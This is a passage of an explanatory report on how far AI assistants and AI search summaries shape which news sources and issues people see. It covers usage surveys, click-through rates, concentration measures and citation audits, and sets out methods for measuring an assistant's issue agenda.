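| Used an assistant in the past week | 34% | 51% | Generative AI and News, six countries with earlier data |
| Used one to get information in the past week | 24% | 38% | Generative AI and News |
| Used one for news | 6% | 9% | Generative AI and News, six countries with earlier data |
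| Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 7% | 10% | Digital News Report |
| Named AI as their main source of news | – | 1% | Digital News Report |

Many of the people in the 57% saw an AI answer only because it appeared above the links when they searched for something, such as a recipe. Google also turns off AI Overviews for some news queries, especially about breaking news, and shows a carousel of articles instead, so the 57% figure overstates how often people see an AI account of the day's events. The 51% includes people who use an assistant only to draft emails.

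The share of people who use assistants to learn about public affairs probably lies between the 9% and the 38%. Someone who asks how the asylum system works is learning about a political issue, but may not call that getting news. The surveys don't separate such questions from those about tax forms or houseplants.

All of these figures are growing quickly. In the six countries, use for news was 3% in 2024 and use for information was 11%. The researchers treat differences of two percentage points or less as meaningless because YouGov's panel is not a random sample, so the rise in news use from 6% to 9% is only just large enough to count. Most of the growth that the Digital News Report found was in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe. News use was flat in the UK and the US, according to Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

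### The same month, 13% and 32%

American surveys show how much the wording of questions matters. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 49% used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information and 13% used them to get news. In the same month, the Media Insight Project (2026), a polling partnership, found that 32% of Americans got news from chatbots at least occasionally.

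The two surveys got different results because they asked different questions, not because opinion changed. The Media Insight Project told people that news included sports, traffic and weather, and it offered "less than once a week" as an answer. Pew's 13% comes from a question about what people use chatbots for, which probably brings to mind only deliberate and fairly regular use. When Pew later asked how often people got news from chatbots, with "rarely" among the options, its figure was 35%.

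The later survey, in August, is better for tracking change because Pew had asked the same question a year earlier. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% did so often, 65% never did, and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news. Pew's trend for general chatbot use is less reliable because, before 2026, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to their June report.

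AI summaries in search results reach far more Americans than chatbots do. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% came across them at least sometimes and 59% often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though Eddy cautions that people may just be noticing them more. Seeing a summary doesn't mean reading it, and 60% said in February that they ever read them. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, so Google may be gaining more editorial reach through its summaries than any company has through a standalone chatbot. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the summaries people read are about public affairs.

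### The people who use assistants for news

Young people and people already interested in news are the most likely to use chatbots for news. In the Digital News Report, 17% of the youngest age group used them for news each week, compared with 5% of the oldest. So did 19% of people who were extremely interested in news and 7% of those who were not very interested. Use was also above average among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who tend to follow the news closely.

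This weakens the case for a large agenda-setting effect at present, since well-informed people with many other sources are the hardest to influence. For now, the people whose priorities a chatbot could most easily change mostly don't ask it about the news. However, they do see AI summaries when they search, whether or not they are interested in news.

Adoption among non-users may be slow. Roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, and six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. Only 5% of non-users thought it highly likely that they would start within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If all of them did, the share of adults using chatbots would rise from 49% to about 60%. These answers are a weak guide to future use, because people are poor at predicting their own use of new technology.

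Across the Digital News Report's markets, 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was much higher among chatbot users (44%) than among non-users (17%). The nine-country study found a higher figure by asking people about their own experience, with 72% of those who had used AI for news saying they trusted the answers. It is hard to know whether using assistants makes people trust them or whether people who already trust them are more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute found that use is much more closely linked to trust for chatbots than for social media, where people may come across news while visiting for other reasons.

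Simon reports that 64% chose speed and ease as the main reason they use AI, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. In Pew's August survey, 57% of Americans who ever got news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. People can evidently notice errors and keep using a source. They are much less likely to notice an issue that an answer left out, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

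### How often people open the sources

Users who open the cited articles see what the editors thought important as well as what the assistant selected. Across 27 markets, 4% of people said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who don't use chatbots for news. Only 9% of people in these markets did use them for news, so the 4% is nearly half of that group. Tobitt reports the figure for people who use chatbots for news as 42%.

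These are people's own accounts of their habits, and respondents tend to overstate conduct that sounds responsible, such as checking sources. Logs of what people did would be better, and the closest thing to them is Iannelli and Ai (2026), *The New Shape of Search*, which used software that recorded the browsing of volunteers in the US and Britain during February 2026. The study grouped each person's activity into sessions, starting a new one after 30 minutes of inactivity, and looked at when searches and page visits happened relative to the messages exchanged with an assistant.

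In 34.1% of sessions involving an assistant, people visited no other web page or search engine. In another 18.3%, they visited one only before the conversation began. In total, just over half of the sessions contained no web visit after the first message, and so no click on a source in the browser. In the rest, people may have opened a cited page or something unrelated. The sessions covered every subject, from coding to shopping, so the proportion for news could be higher or lower.

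Chatbot users who click on links also do so for somewhat different reasons than search and social media users. The most common reason on every platform was wanting more detail, but 51% of chatbot users gave it, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely to want to verify the news or find out about its source. If people open links mainly when they are suspicious of an answer, links offer little protection against answers that are accurate but one-sided.

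### Replacing search and news, or following them

If people use assistants instead of reading newspapers and searching the web, developers gain the agenda-setting power that editors lose. Developers have less power if people use assistants alongside these sources, because users still get other views of the world.

*People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports a finding by the analytics firm Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. This shows that few of them have abandoned Google, but not whether they search less, since a person who cut their searches by nine-tenths would still be in the 95%. Southern also cites research that found fewer searches and fewer clicks. In the nine-country study, people who used AI for information said they were using both news and search engines less, with a larger drop for search. By their account, assistants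 compete more with search engines such as Google than with news.

Self-reports of doing something "less" are unreliable, and records of behaviour don't clearly support them. Iannelli and Ai cite a large study that followed the same users before and after they adopted an assistant and found no drop in searching. But they warn that people tend to adopt assistants during bursts of activity, such as a research project, when they also search more, and this could hide a fall.

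Iannelli and Ai look at the order of people's activity rather than its volume. In sessions built around a search engine, people usually searched first and then read pages. In assistant sessions, they more often read first and then asked. Within the same people, the two patterns differed by about 21 percentage points, and the difference appeared again in a second month. Averaged across users, about 46% of assistant sessions also included a search.

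The study has weaknesses. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, an AI search company, and they did not disclose the panel's size. They left out mobile apps and AI summaries in search. They also did not record what people read or asked, so they can't tell whether the pages people visited before a conversation were news about its subject. These weaknesses limit how far the percentages apply to news, but they don't obviously explain why the order reverses.

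Survey data on chatbot use fits the idea that people often turn to an assistant with a topic already in mind. The most common use among news users, reported by 42% across 45 markets, was asking a follow-up question. About a third asked for summaries, and about a third asked for help judging whether a source was reliable. Someone who asks a follow-up question about a deportation case was already thinking about deportation, probably because of an editor or a friend. When people ask for the latest news, as 35% did, the assistant picks the stories. That was the most common use in Taiwan and South Korea, so the potential for traditional issue agenda-setting is probably greater there than in countries where people mostly ask follow-up questions.

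### Ofcom's share of references

A count of users doesn't distinguish someone who asks ChatGPT about the news once a week from someone who asks every morning. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, developed a measure that accounts for frequency. Its purpose is to assess media plurality, which means that no single owner or channel dominates the news and opinion people receive. Ofcom asks people which news sources they use and how often. Each mention of a source is a reference, weighted by frequency, and a source's share of references is its weighted total divided by the total for all sources.

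Suppose that of 100 people, 60 watch television news daily, 30 read a news website daily and 10 use a chatbot for news once a week. Daily use has a weight of 7 and weekly use a weight of 1.

| Source | People | Weight | References | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television news | 60 | 7 | 420 | 65.6% |
| News website | 30 | 7 | 210 | 32.8% |
| Chatbot | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.6% |

The chatbot reaches 10% of people but has 10 of the 640 references, or 1.6%. If the same ten people started asking it daily, it would have 70 of 700 references, or 10%. A survey that tracked only weekly reach would not show this change.

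This can be tried on data from the Media Insight Project, which found that 10% of Americans got news from chatbots at least daily, 10% several times a week and 4% once a week. With weights of 7, 3 and 1, and nothing for rarer use, chatbots have about 5% of all references across nine kinds of source, including television, radio, print, news sites and podcasts. Television has about 20% and search engines 13%. Adding social media would lower every share. The 5% covers all chatbots together, so each developer's share is smaller. Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Copilot, with many people using more than one.

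The result depends on how one classifies search. If AI summaries supplied the news in half of the references to search engines, the AI share would more than double, to about 12%. People can't reliably report this. In Pew's August survey, 9% were not sure how often they saw such summaries.

It is harder to decide whom to credit. If a user asks about a change to asylum rules and the assistant's answer relies on a BBC report, the reference could be credited to the BBC or to the assistant. Broadcasting has a similar problem because ITN produces the news for several British television channels. Ofcom has calculated shares both at the wholesale level, for the organisation that makes the news, and at the retail level, for the brand that delivers it. An assistant could be treated as a retailer, with the BBC as its wholesaler.

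The comparison is imperfect because ITN decides what goes into its programme and in what order, and the channel broadcasts it whole. An assistant may take two facts from the BBC and three from elsewhere, drop the BBC's main point and write its own opening. Credit should therefore be split between the assistant, which made these choices, and the BBC, which decided to send a reporter and without which there might be no answer.

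Suppose all 100 people gave up television and websites and asked one chatbot every day, and that it drew equally on 20 outlets. Each outlet would have 5% of references at the wholesale level, which looks like a very plural market, but one company would have 100% at the retail level. The retail figure is the better guide to the developer's power, because the developer could drop any of the outlets and they could do little about it. The wholesale figure still matters because the assistant would have much less to choose from if 18 of the 20 outlets disappeared. A regulator would need to calculate both. Surveys can supply only the retail figure, because few users could name the outlets behind last week's answers. The wholesale figure has to come from the assistant's citations.

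## Measuring which sources assistants use

To find out which outlets supply an assistant's answers, researchers audit it by sending it a planned set of questions and analysing the responses. Nearly every step involves a choice that can change the result.

### How a source audit works

Minici and colleagues compared three models over a week and found that each favoured different kinds of outlet. They followed a procedure that most source audits share. They took about half of their 24 topics from a list of controversial issues and the rest from current events, such as Poland's presidential election. They named each topic by the title of its Wikipedia article so that the wording would not favour a side. Then they told each model to fetch the ten latest online articles on the topic, with web addresses.

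They asked every question at 8 p.m. each day, with the location set to the United States. Repetition is necessary because the news changes and a model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure that variation, they asked OpenAI's model about ten topics ten times each. The median overlap between two lists of pages was 0.8, the same as for two nine-page lists that share eight pages. They also reran the audit with 16 short descriptions of the reader, combining age, sex, wealth and political leaning, and found no significant change. That suggests the results hold for different kinds of new user, though a one-line description contains much less information than months of stored memories.

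The researchers then reduced every link to its domain, so that all BBC pages counted as one source. They looked up each domain's reliability and political leaning in Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation that scores publishers. The choice of rater affected the results. On these scores, Anthropic's model cited slightly less factual outlets than Google News did. When the researchers switched to a list of reliable and unreliable sources that Wikipedia's editors maintain, all three models cited more reliable outlets than Google News did.

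The last step was to compare the models with a baseline, Google News, which showed about 20 different outlets per topic over the week. OpenAI's model showed 11, Anthropic's 13 and Google's 15, though the gap between Google's model and Google News was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of baseline affects how narrow these figures look, because even 11 outlets is many compared with a single newspaper. Ordinary Google search would have been a different test, since it mixes news with encyclopedias, shops and official sites.

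### How the questions shape the result

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations in answers to real users' questions from March to May 2025. The questions came from AI Search Arena, a website where users compare two systems' answers side by side. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, because most questions were about topics such as technology and entertainment. Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, instead asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about current events in German and French. Journalism supplied 73% of ChatGPT's sources and 67% of Perplexity's.

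Both results can be right. Real users' questions show what people encounter, but too few concern public affairs to reveal much about any one issue. Questions written by researchers produce plenty of news but may not resemble what people type. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, criticised earlier research in *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026) for using almost only idealised prompts. Its own study looked at whether people use keywords or full sentences when they ask chatbots about politics, and how often their questions trigger a web search.

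Some researchers write their questions from published articles. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, generated 2,100 questions from stories that six regional BBC services had published within the previous day or so. This method is a good test of whether a chatbot can find a particular fact in the news, but a poor test of which outlets it would use to answer an open question. It also favours any developer with better access to the BBC's pages, as Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge.

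The Decoder reported on a study by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues that compared the web version of ChatGPT with its API. *Welt* and *Bild*, two German outlets owned by OpenAI's licensing partner Axel Springer, received about 13% of all references on the web and 2% through the API. *Welt* was the most-cited source on the web and ranked 61st through the API. An API audit may therefore understate how much the web version favours partners. Minici and colleagues used APIs and still found that OpenAI's model gave 68 outlets with OpenAI partnerships higher positions and more space than other systems did.

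### Concentration as a number of equal sources

After counting citations, researchers usually measure how concentrated they are with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share of citations. It is 10,000 if one outlet receives every citation, and it approaches zero as citations are spread over many outlets with small shares.

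Squaring the shares gives the largest outlets most of the weight. If one outlet supplies half of an assistant's citations and 50 others supply 1% each, the HHI is 50² + 50 × 1² = 2,550, of which 2,500 comes from the large outlet.

The index is easier to read as a number of equal-sized outlets. If N outlets have equal shares, each has 100/N per cent, and the HHI is N × (100/N)², or 10,000/N. Dividing 10,000 by any HHI therefore gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same HHI. The 51 outlets in the example are about as concentrated as four equal-sized ones.

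Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) applied the index to visits in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*. They used Semrush's monthly estimates of traffic to 8,082 news and media websites from organic search (the unpaid results of ordinary search engines) and from five AI platforms between January 2022 and December 2025. The table gives their 2025 figures for organic search and for the platforms with the lowest and highest HHI. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude fell in between.

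| Where the visits came from | HHI | Equal-sized sources | Factual score (0 is best, 10 worst) | Slant (−10 left, +10 right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic search | 57 | about 175 | 2.50 | −0.43 |
| Grok | 166 | about 60 | 2.18 | −0.47 |
| Perplexity | 475 | about 21 | 1.68 | −0.41 |

By this measure, visits from Perplexity were about eight times as concentrated as visits from search. The figures cover only sites that Media Bias/Fact Check has rated, which include academic journals and foundations as well as news outlets.

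Yang measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every outlet gets the same number of citations and 1 when a single outlet gets them all. It was 0.83 for OpenAI's models, 0.77 for Perplexity's and 0.69 for Google's. But Google looks more concentrated than Perplexity when measured by the share of news citations that went to the 20 most cited outlets, which was 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. The two measures rank them differently because Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets, many only once or twice, while Google cited 881. Having many rarely cited outlets raises the Gini coefficient, even though it means that users see more outlets. It hardly affects the HHI, so the HHI is the better guide to how far an assistant depends on a few sources.

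The citation shares Yang published imply an HHI of roughly 800 for OpenAI's models, equivalent to 12 equal-sized outlets. Reuters, with 22.8% of the models' news citations, and the Associated Press, with 12.2%, account for about 670 of that total. Google and Perplexity each have the equivalent of more than 80 equal-sized outlets.

Perplexity is the most concentrated platform in Zhou and colleagues' data and one of the least concentrated in Yang's. The studies cover different months and sets of sites, and Yang counted citations while Zhou and colleagues counted visits.

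### What clicks leave out

Referral traffic records which links people clicked but doesn't measure what they read in the answer. If ChatGPT cites *The Guardian* in 1,000 answers about immigration and a law journal in ten, and ten readers click through to each, the two sources get equal traffic even though *The Guardian* informed a hundred times as many answers. Iannelli and Ai found that many assistant sessions involve no later web visit. Click counts therefore miss many answers.

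Even a complete list of citations would not show everything an assistant used. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites work by Strauss and colleagues that separates the pages a system apparently visited from those it cited. A page may influence an answer without appearing in the citations or the traffic.

Traffic also reflects what people use each product for. Academic journals received 10–16% of the visits from AI platforms in Zhou and colleagues' data, compared with 1.7% of those from search. Organisations and foundations received 22–34%, compared with 10.9%, while newspapers received 6–13%, compared with 23.6%. A student may use Perplexity to find studies on asylum, for example, and Google to check football scores. This difference in use probably explains part of why the AI platforms' factual scores were 13–33% better than search's, so the scores don't show that AI platforms send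 people to better news.

The differences in average slant are tiny. Claude was the outlier at −0.72, and Zhou and colleagues call it markedly more left-leaning than the others. But the scale has 20 points, and they class every site between −2 and +2 as "least biased". The share of visits that went to sites rated as centrist differed more, at 53–66% for AI platforms and 31.2% for search. Search has a similar average because it sends a larger share of its visits to both left-leaning and right-leaning sites.

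### Publishers that block the crawlers

Assistants leave out some sources because publishers block them. A website can use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and the main AI companies have publicly committed to obeying it. Zhou and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct the history of these files for 8,082 sites, counting bots that fetch pages for search or for a user's question but not those that only collect training data. By December 2025, 2,613 sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point, 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, 484 Claude and 271 Grok. Gemini's total was 2,871, but it falls to 412 if a Google setting that covers both training and answers is excluded.

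Reliable sites were more likely to block crawlers. Depending on the platform, 85–97% of the sites that blocked crawlers had a high or very high factual rating, compared with 54.5% of all sites in the sample. Newspapers made up 47–96% of the blocking sites but only about a quarter of the sample. Zhou and colleagues weighted the remaining sites by their 2022 search traffic so that later changes in demand would not affect the results. The pool of sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity had become more concentrated, less factual and more right-leaning. Gemini's pool had also become more concentrated, but its quality and slant had barely changed.

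After publishers blocked Perplexity from their sites, their traffic from it fell by 46–48% relative to publishers that had not. Traffic to the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so blocking very likely caused the drop. Oddly, about half of the visits continued. Perplexity may have found some links through other search services or kept older copies of pages, and Semrush's traffic estimates may contain errors.

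Zhou and colleagues also tried to find out where the lost visits went. For each site, they calculated the share of its peers, weighted by size, that had blocked Perplexity. When that share rose by ten percentage points among sites of similar size, a site's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The rise was 17% when peers were sites of similar factual quality and 4% when they were sites of similar slant. The largest sites gained the most, and the smallest gained nothing. When unreliable sites blocked Perplexity, other unreliable sites also lost visits, which suggests that the traffic moved to more reliable ones.

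These results are plausible in direction but not in magnitude. If sites with a tenth of the traffic in a size group lose half of their visits, about 5% of the group's visits could go elsewhere. That could raise the other sites' traffic by about 5% on average, a tenth of the estimate. The statistical model removes growth common to all sites, but not growth that favours large ones, so it may have counted Perplexity's general drift toward large sites as a response to blocking. The researchers checked their result by randomly shuffling the sites' size and quality labels, but this would not expose the problem, because shuffling also breaks any link between size and growth.

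The HHI of Perplexity's visits rose from about 260 when the data began to about 590 at the end of 2025, equivalent to a fall from 38 equal-sized sources to 17. The pool of sites open to it became only slightly more concentrated over the same period, so publishers' blocks can explain only a small part of the change. Most of it must have come from Perplexity's own selection or from what its users wanted.

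### Left or right of what?

Audits of the political leaning of assistants' sources can seem contradictory because they make different comparisons. Yang found a "pronounced liberal bias" by comparing the shares of news citations that went to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Depending on the company, 14.5–26.3% went to left-leaning outlets and no more than 1.2% to right-leaning ones, while the rest went mostly to outlets in the centre. Minici and colleagues found that two of their three models cited outlets to the right of those on Google News. Earlier audits found that Google's results also lean left, so an assistant can cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets and still be to the right of Google.

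Yang's ratings are also based on the party registration of the Twitter users who shared each site, whereas Minici and colleagues' are based on raters' judgments of the outlets. The two kinds of rating can disagree because a site with a Democratic audience doesn't necessarily take a Democratic line.

The most useful baseline for measuring agenda-setting is what the same person would have seen without the assistant. That is usually a page of search results, since assistants seem to replace web searches more than news reading.

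Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) made this comparison directly in *The Rise of AI Search*. They sent Google the same set of roughly 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries, and compared the AI Overviews with the ordinary results. The AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. They cited more low-credibility outlets and fewer high-credibility ones, and more outlets from the right and centre and fewer from the left. Because the searches were identical, differences in what people ask cannot explain these results, as they could in the traffic data.

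But few of the searches were about the news. Almost 90% came from three collections of general questions, drawn from Google, Microsoft and Quora, and all were in English. The credibility result may therefore apply more to health or household questions than to immigration policy.

Aral and colleagues also found that the share of Covid searches that Google answered with an AI Overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Half of the Covid answers showed no references, compared with 8% of answers on other subjects. An audit that counts citations cannot measure which sources were used in answers without references.

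### Canada, Germany and Britain

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University, tested how assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI use Canadian journalism. It first asked them, with web search switched off, about 2,267 national stories published between January 2024 and February 2026. When a story was old enough to be in a model's training data, 74% of answers showed at least some knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% gave no source of any kind, so an audit of citations cannot detect this reliance on journalism.

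They then switched search on and asked about the subjects of 140 recent articles. Of the answers to plain questions, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini linked to one most often (69%) and named one least often (2%). When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74–97% of answers. The low rates for ordinary questions therefore result from how developers have set up their products, which they could change.

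A link may also credit the wrong newsroom. Bridgman and Owen checked a few questions in the consumer apps. In one case, Claude found facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled condominium project at a shopping mall, but attributed them to *Toronto Life*, which was free to read. Someone calculating Ofcom's wholesale shares from citations would credit *Toronto Life* with the *Star*'s reporting.

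Totals across several assistants can mislead too. With search off, the models named outlets as the source of a claim 761 times, and Grok alone produced 95% of those mentions. The public broadcaster CBC News led with 238, but the ranking mostly describes Grok. Claude tended to say that it did not know and to suggest outlets to check, usually CBC, *The Globe and Mail* and CTV.

In Germany, the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation asked five systems for the day's news on subjects such as domestic politics, business and migration. According to Fink & Fuchs' *How AI Chooses Its News Sources*, the 675 prompts produced 4,811 citations to 554 domains, most of them cited only occasionally. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews cited the public broadcaster's Tagesschau site most often, Claude cited ZDFheute, and Gemini cited Deutschlandfunk. ChatGPT cited *Welt* more often than the other nine outlets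 in its top ten combined. Agora suggests that OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer may be one reason. Agora also found that the chatbots, especially Claude, cited a Russian disinformation network as legitimate news, according to OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026).

Because the systems favour different outlets, concentration within each system need not produce concentration across a country. If Germans divided their questions evenly among the five systems, no single newsroom would dominate, but if most Germans used ChatGPT, *Welt* would have a great deal of influence.

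British results show the effects of both licensing and blocking. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, found in *Revealed* (2026) that ChatGPT's three main news sources were *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent*. *The Guardian*'s owner has a partnership with OpenAI. ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC. IPPR notes that AI tools pay for and prioritise some outlets and exclude others that block access, so the BBC's low position may be a poor guide to how ChatGPT would rank its journalism with full access.

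### Languages and local papers

Suzgun and colleagues found the clearest sign that an assistant's sources depend on the user's language. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots their BBC questions in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. In response to Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. They chose the right answer to 79% of the Hindi questions, compared with 89–91% in each of the other languages. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so the problem lay in finding the right pages. English pages on the same subject often reported different details.

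When an assistant relies on English Wikipedia, the effect goes beyond accuracy, because it bypasses Hindi-language editors' decisions about which aspects of a story are important to their readers. The BBC is easy for search systems to find, so the chatbots would probably do worse with less prominent Hindi outlets.

Local news has received much less attention. Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes audited its presence on Google News in 2020, and Yang cites their study among those that found results concentrated on a few popular outlets. The larger audits of assistants mostly do not cover it. Minici and colleagues left out local news, and Bridgman and Owen took their stories from national outlets. The regional Postmedia papers that serve Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly appeared in the Canadian answers, partly because the questions were about national stories. A fair test would use questions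 about a particular town's council or hospital and compare the assistants' sources with the outlets that actually report there. It would also have to check for partisan sites that pose as local news.

### How quickly audits go out of date

Developers have since released successors to all the models that these audits tested.

| Study | Period | What it tested | Questions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
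| Yang | March–May 2025 | 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity | Real users' questions on any subject | Between companies |
| Minici and colleagues | May 2025 | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Latest news on 24 topics | Google News |
| Aral and colleagues | October 2024–November 2025 | Google AI Overviews | Collected searches, mostly general | Ordinary Google results |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Visits from five AI platforms | Whatever users asked | Organic search |
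| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 | Facts from BBC stories | Between models and languages |
| Bridgman and Owen | February 2026 | Mainly GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast | Canadian news stories | Between companies |

An assistant may keep citing similar sources when its company releases a new model. Yang scored how similar models' news citations were, with 1 meaning that they cited sources in identical proportions. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies between 0.11 and 0.58. This suggests that the choice of sources depends more on the company's search system than on the particular model. Bridgman and Owen's small test of more expensive models gives some support for this in how often answers named the source or covered its reporting,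 but the models seemed to differ in how often they linked to Canadian sites.

A search system can change without a new model, however, as the sudden fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit in August 2026 suggests. An audit from early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a current product, whichever model it runs on. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) also criticises some earlier studies for relying on fixed sets of queries collected before the feature reached its present scale. Patterns that recur across companies and years, such as the tendency to favour large outlets, are the most likely to last.

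### Why concentration is not agenda-setting

Reliance on a few outlets gives their editors more influence over what an assistant can report, but it does not show which issues the assistant emphasizes. Suppose one assistant, with an HHI of 10,000, takes all its news from Reuters and covers trade, health, crime and war in the same proportions as Reuters. Another, with an HHI of 100, draws equally on 100 outlets but uses only their immigration stories. The second assistant would do far more to make immigration seem like the country's main problem.

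The number of outlets is also a poor guide to the number of independent accounts. Gold and Simmons's Iowa dailies would count as 24 sources even though they shared one wire service. OpenAI's heavy use of Reuters and the Associated Press may do less to narrow what people see than the HHI suggests, since a reader of Google News would find the same agencies' stories under many outlets' names.

In most of these audits, the researchers also chose the subject. An assistant asked for the latest news on the Gaza war will return articles about it, and researchers cannot tell from those sources whether the assistant would have mentioned the war to someone who asked only what was happening in the world.

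## Measuring which issues assistants put forward

To measure which issues an assistant raises on its own, researchers have to ask it questions that don't name an issue and count the issues in its answers. The counts give the assistant's agenda, a list of issues ranked by emphasis. Researchers can compare this list with the agendas of the news, the public and the political parties, much as McCombs and Shaw compared the agendas of the press and voters in Chapel Hill. An assistant is harder to study than a newspaper because its emphasis can change with the wording of the question.

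### Compiling the agenda

Researchers might ask an assistant an open question such as "What are the most important issues in this election?" As in a source audit, they need to repeat it over many days. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of searches from Oregon and Frankfurt around the 2020 US election, found news results so volatile that scattered snapshots could miss the overall pattern. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) used a fixed set of questions during the 2024 US campaign, so that changes in the answers would reflect model updates or events rather than new wording. But researchers can't use a fixed set to follow up on a surprising answer or an unexpected event.

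The next step is coding, or recording which issues from a fixed list appear in each answer. Researchers should settle the list before they read the answers, or they could split and merge categories until the ranking looks interesting. *Algorithmic Agenda Setting* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2022) audited Google during the 2020 US election and took its list from a Gallup survey that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The researchers still had to decide how to group the issues. They combined Gallup's "lack of money" and "gap between rich and poor" because a story about wages could belong to either. Merging two issues makes the combined one look more prominent, so a scheme with broad economic categories and narrow social ones will tend to put the economy first.

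Researchers also have to decide what counts as emphasis. If they count each issue once per answer, a passing mention of schools gets the same weight as four paragraphs on crime. Counting words or noting which issue comes first would be closer to how McCombs and Shaw separated major stories from minor ones.

Two people should then code the same sample of answers independently. The share of answers on which they agree is misleading for rare issues. Suppose each coder finds immigration in 10 of 100 answers, and the two agree on 90 of the 100. If each had assigned the ten labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance (8 points) by the most that was possible (18 points). The result is 0.44, which is poor despite the 90% agreement.

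Software now does much of this work. PoltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) describes a review by Frank Baumgartner, Shaun Bevan and Miklós Sebők of how automated classification and AI have transformed agenda-setting research. People still need to check the labels. Trielli and Diakopoulos used a program trained on 1.8 million *New York Times* texts, and one of them reviewed samples of its labels and found about 90% appropriate. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for 15 issues in search results and assistants' answers. They refined its instructions until it coded 100 search results in a row correctly, then found no errors in a fresh random sample of 100. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. A more awkward problem is that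 GPT-4o was coding answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI also makes, so any blind spot they share could go unnoticed.

### Whose agenda to compare it with

The same answers can look balanced or skewed depending on what they are compared with. Trielli and Diakopoulos drew their news agenda from the text of about 27,000 articles by 87 leading American newspapers and digital outlets, whereas Damião and colleagues used the headlines and web addresses of 18,368 election stories from 20 newspapers. Headlines are easier to code, but they miss issues that appear only in the body of an article.

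Damião and colleagues combined two surveys to measure the public's agenda. Pew let people name several issues as important to their vote, and YouGov made them choose one. These questions can produce quite different rankings. If half of a party's voters considered climate change important but very few considered it their top concern, it would rank high in Pew's survey and low in YouGov's.

A party's agenda is the set of issues it wants the election to be about. Researchers can identify it from the party's manifesto, by asking experts which issues the party cares about most, or by counting how often it posts about each issue on its own social media accounts, where no journalist selects the subjects. *Measuring issue importance for political parties using LLMs* uses AI tools to test how much manifestos reveal about issue importance, with experts' judgements as the comparison. The paper separates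 how important an issue is to a party from the party's position on it, and the same distinction applies to assistants. An assistant could describe a green party's tax and climate policies accurately but misrepresent its campaign by giving them equal space.

### How similar are two rankings?

The usual measure of similarity between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho):

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

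Here n is the number of issues, d is the difference between an issue's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

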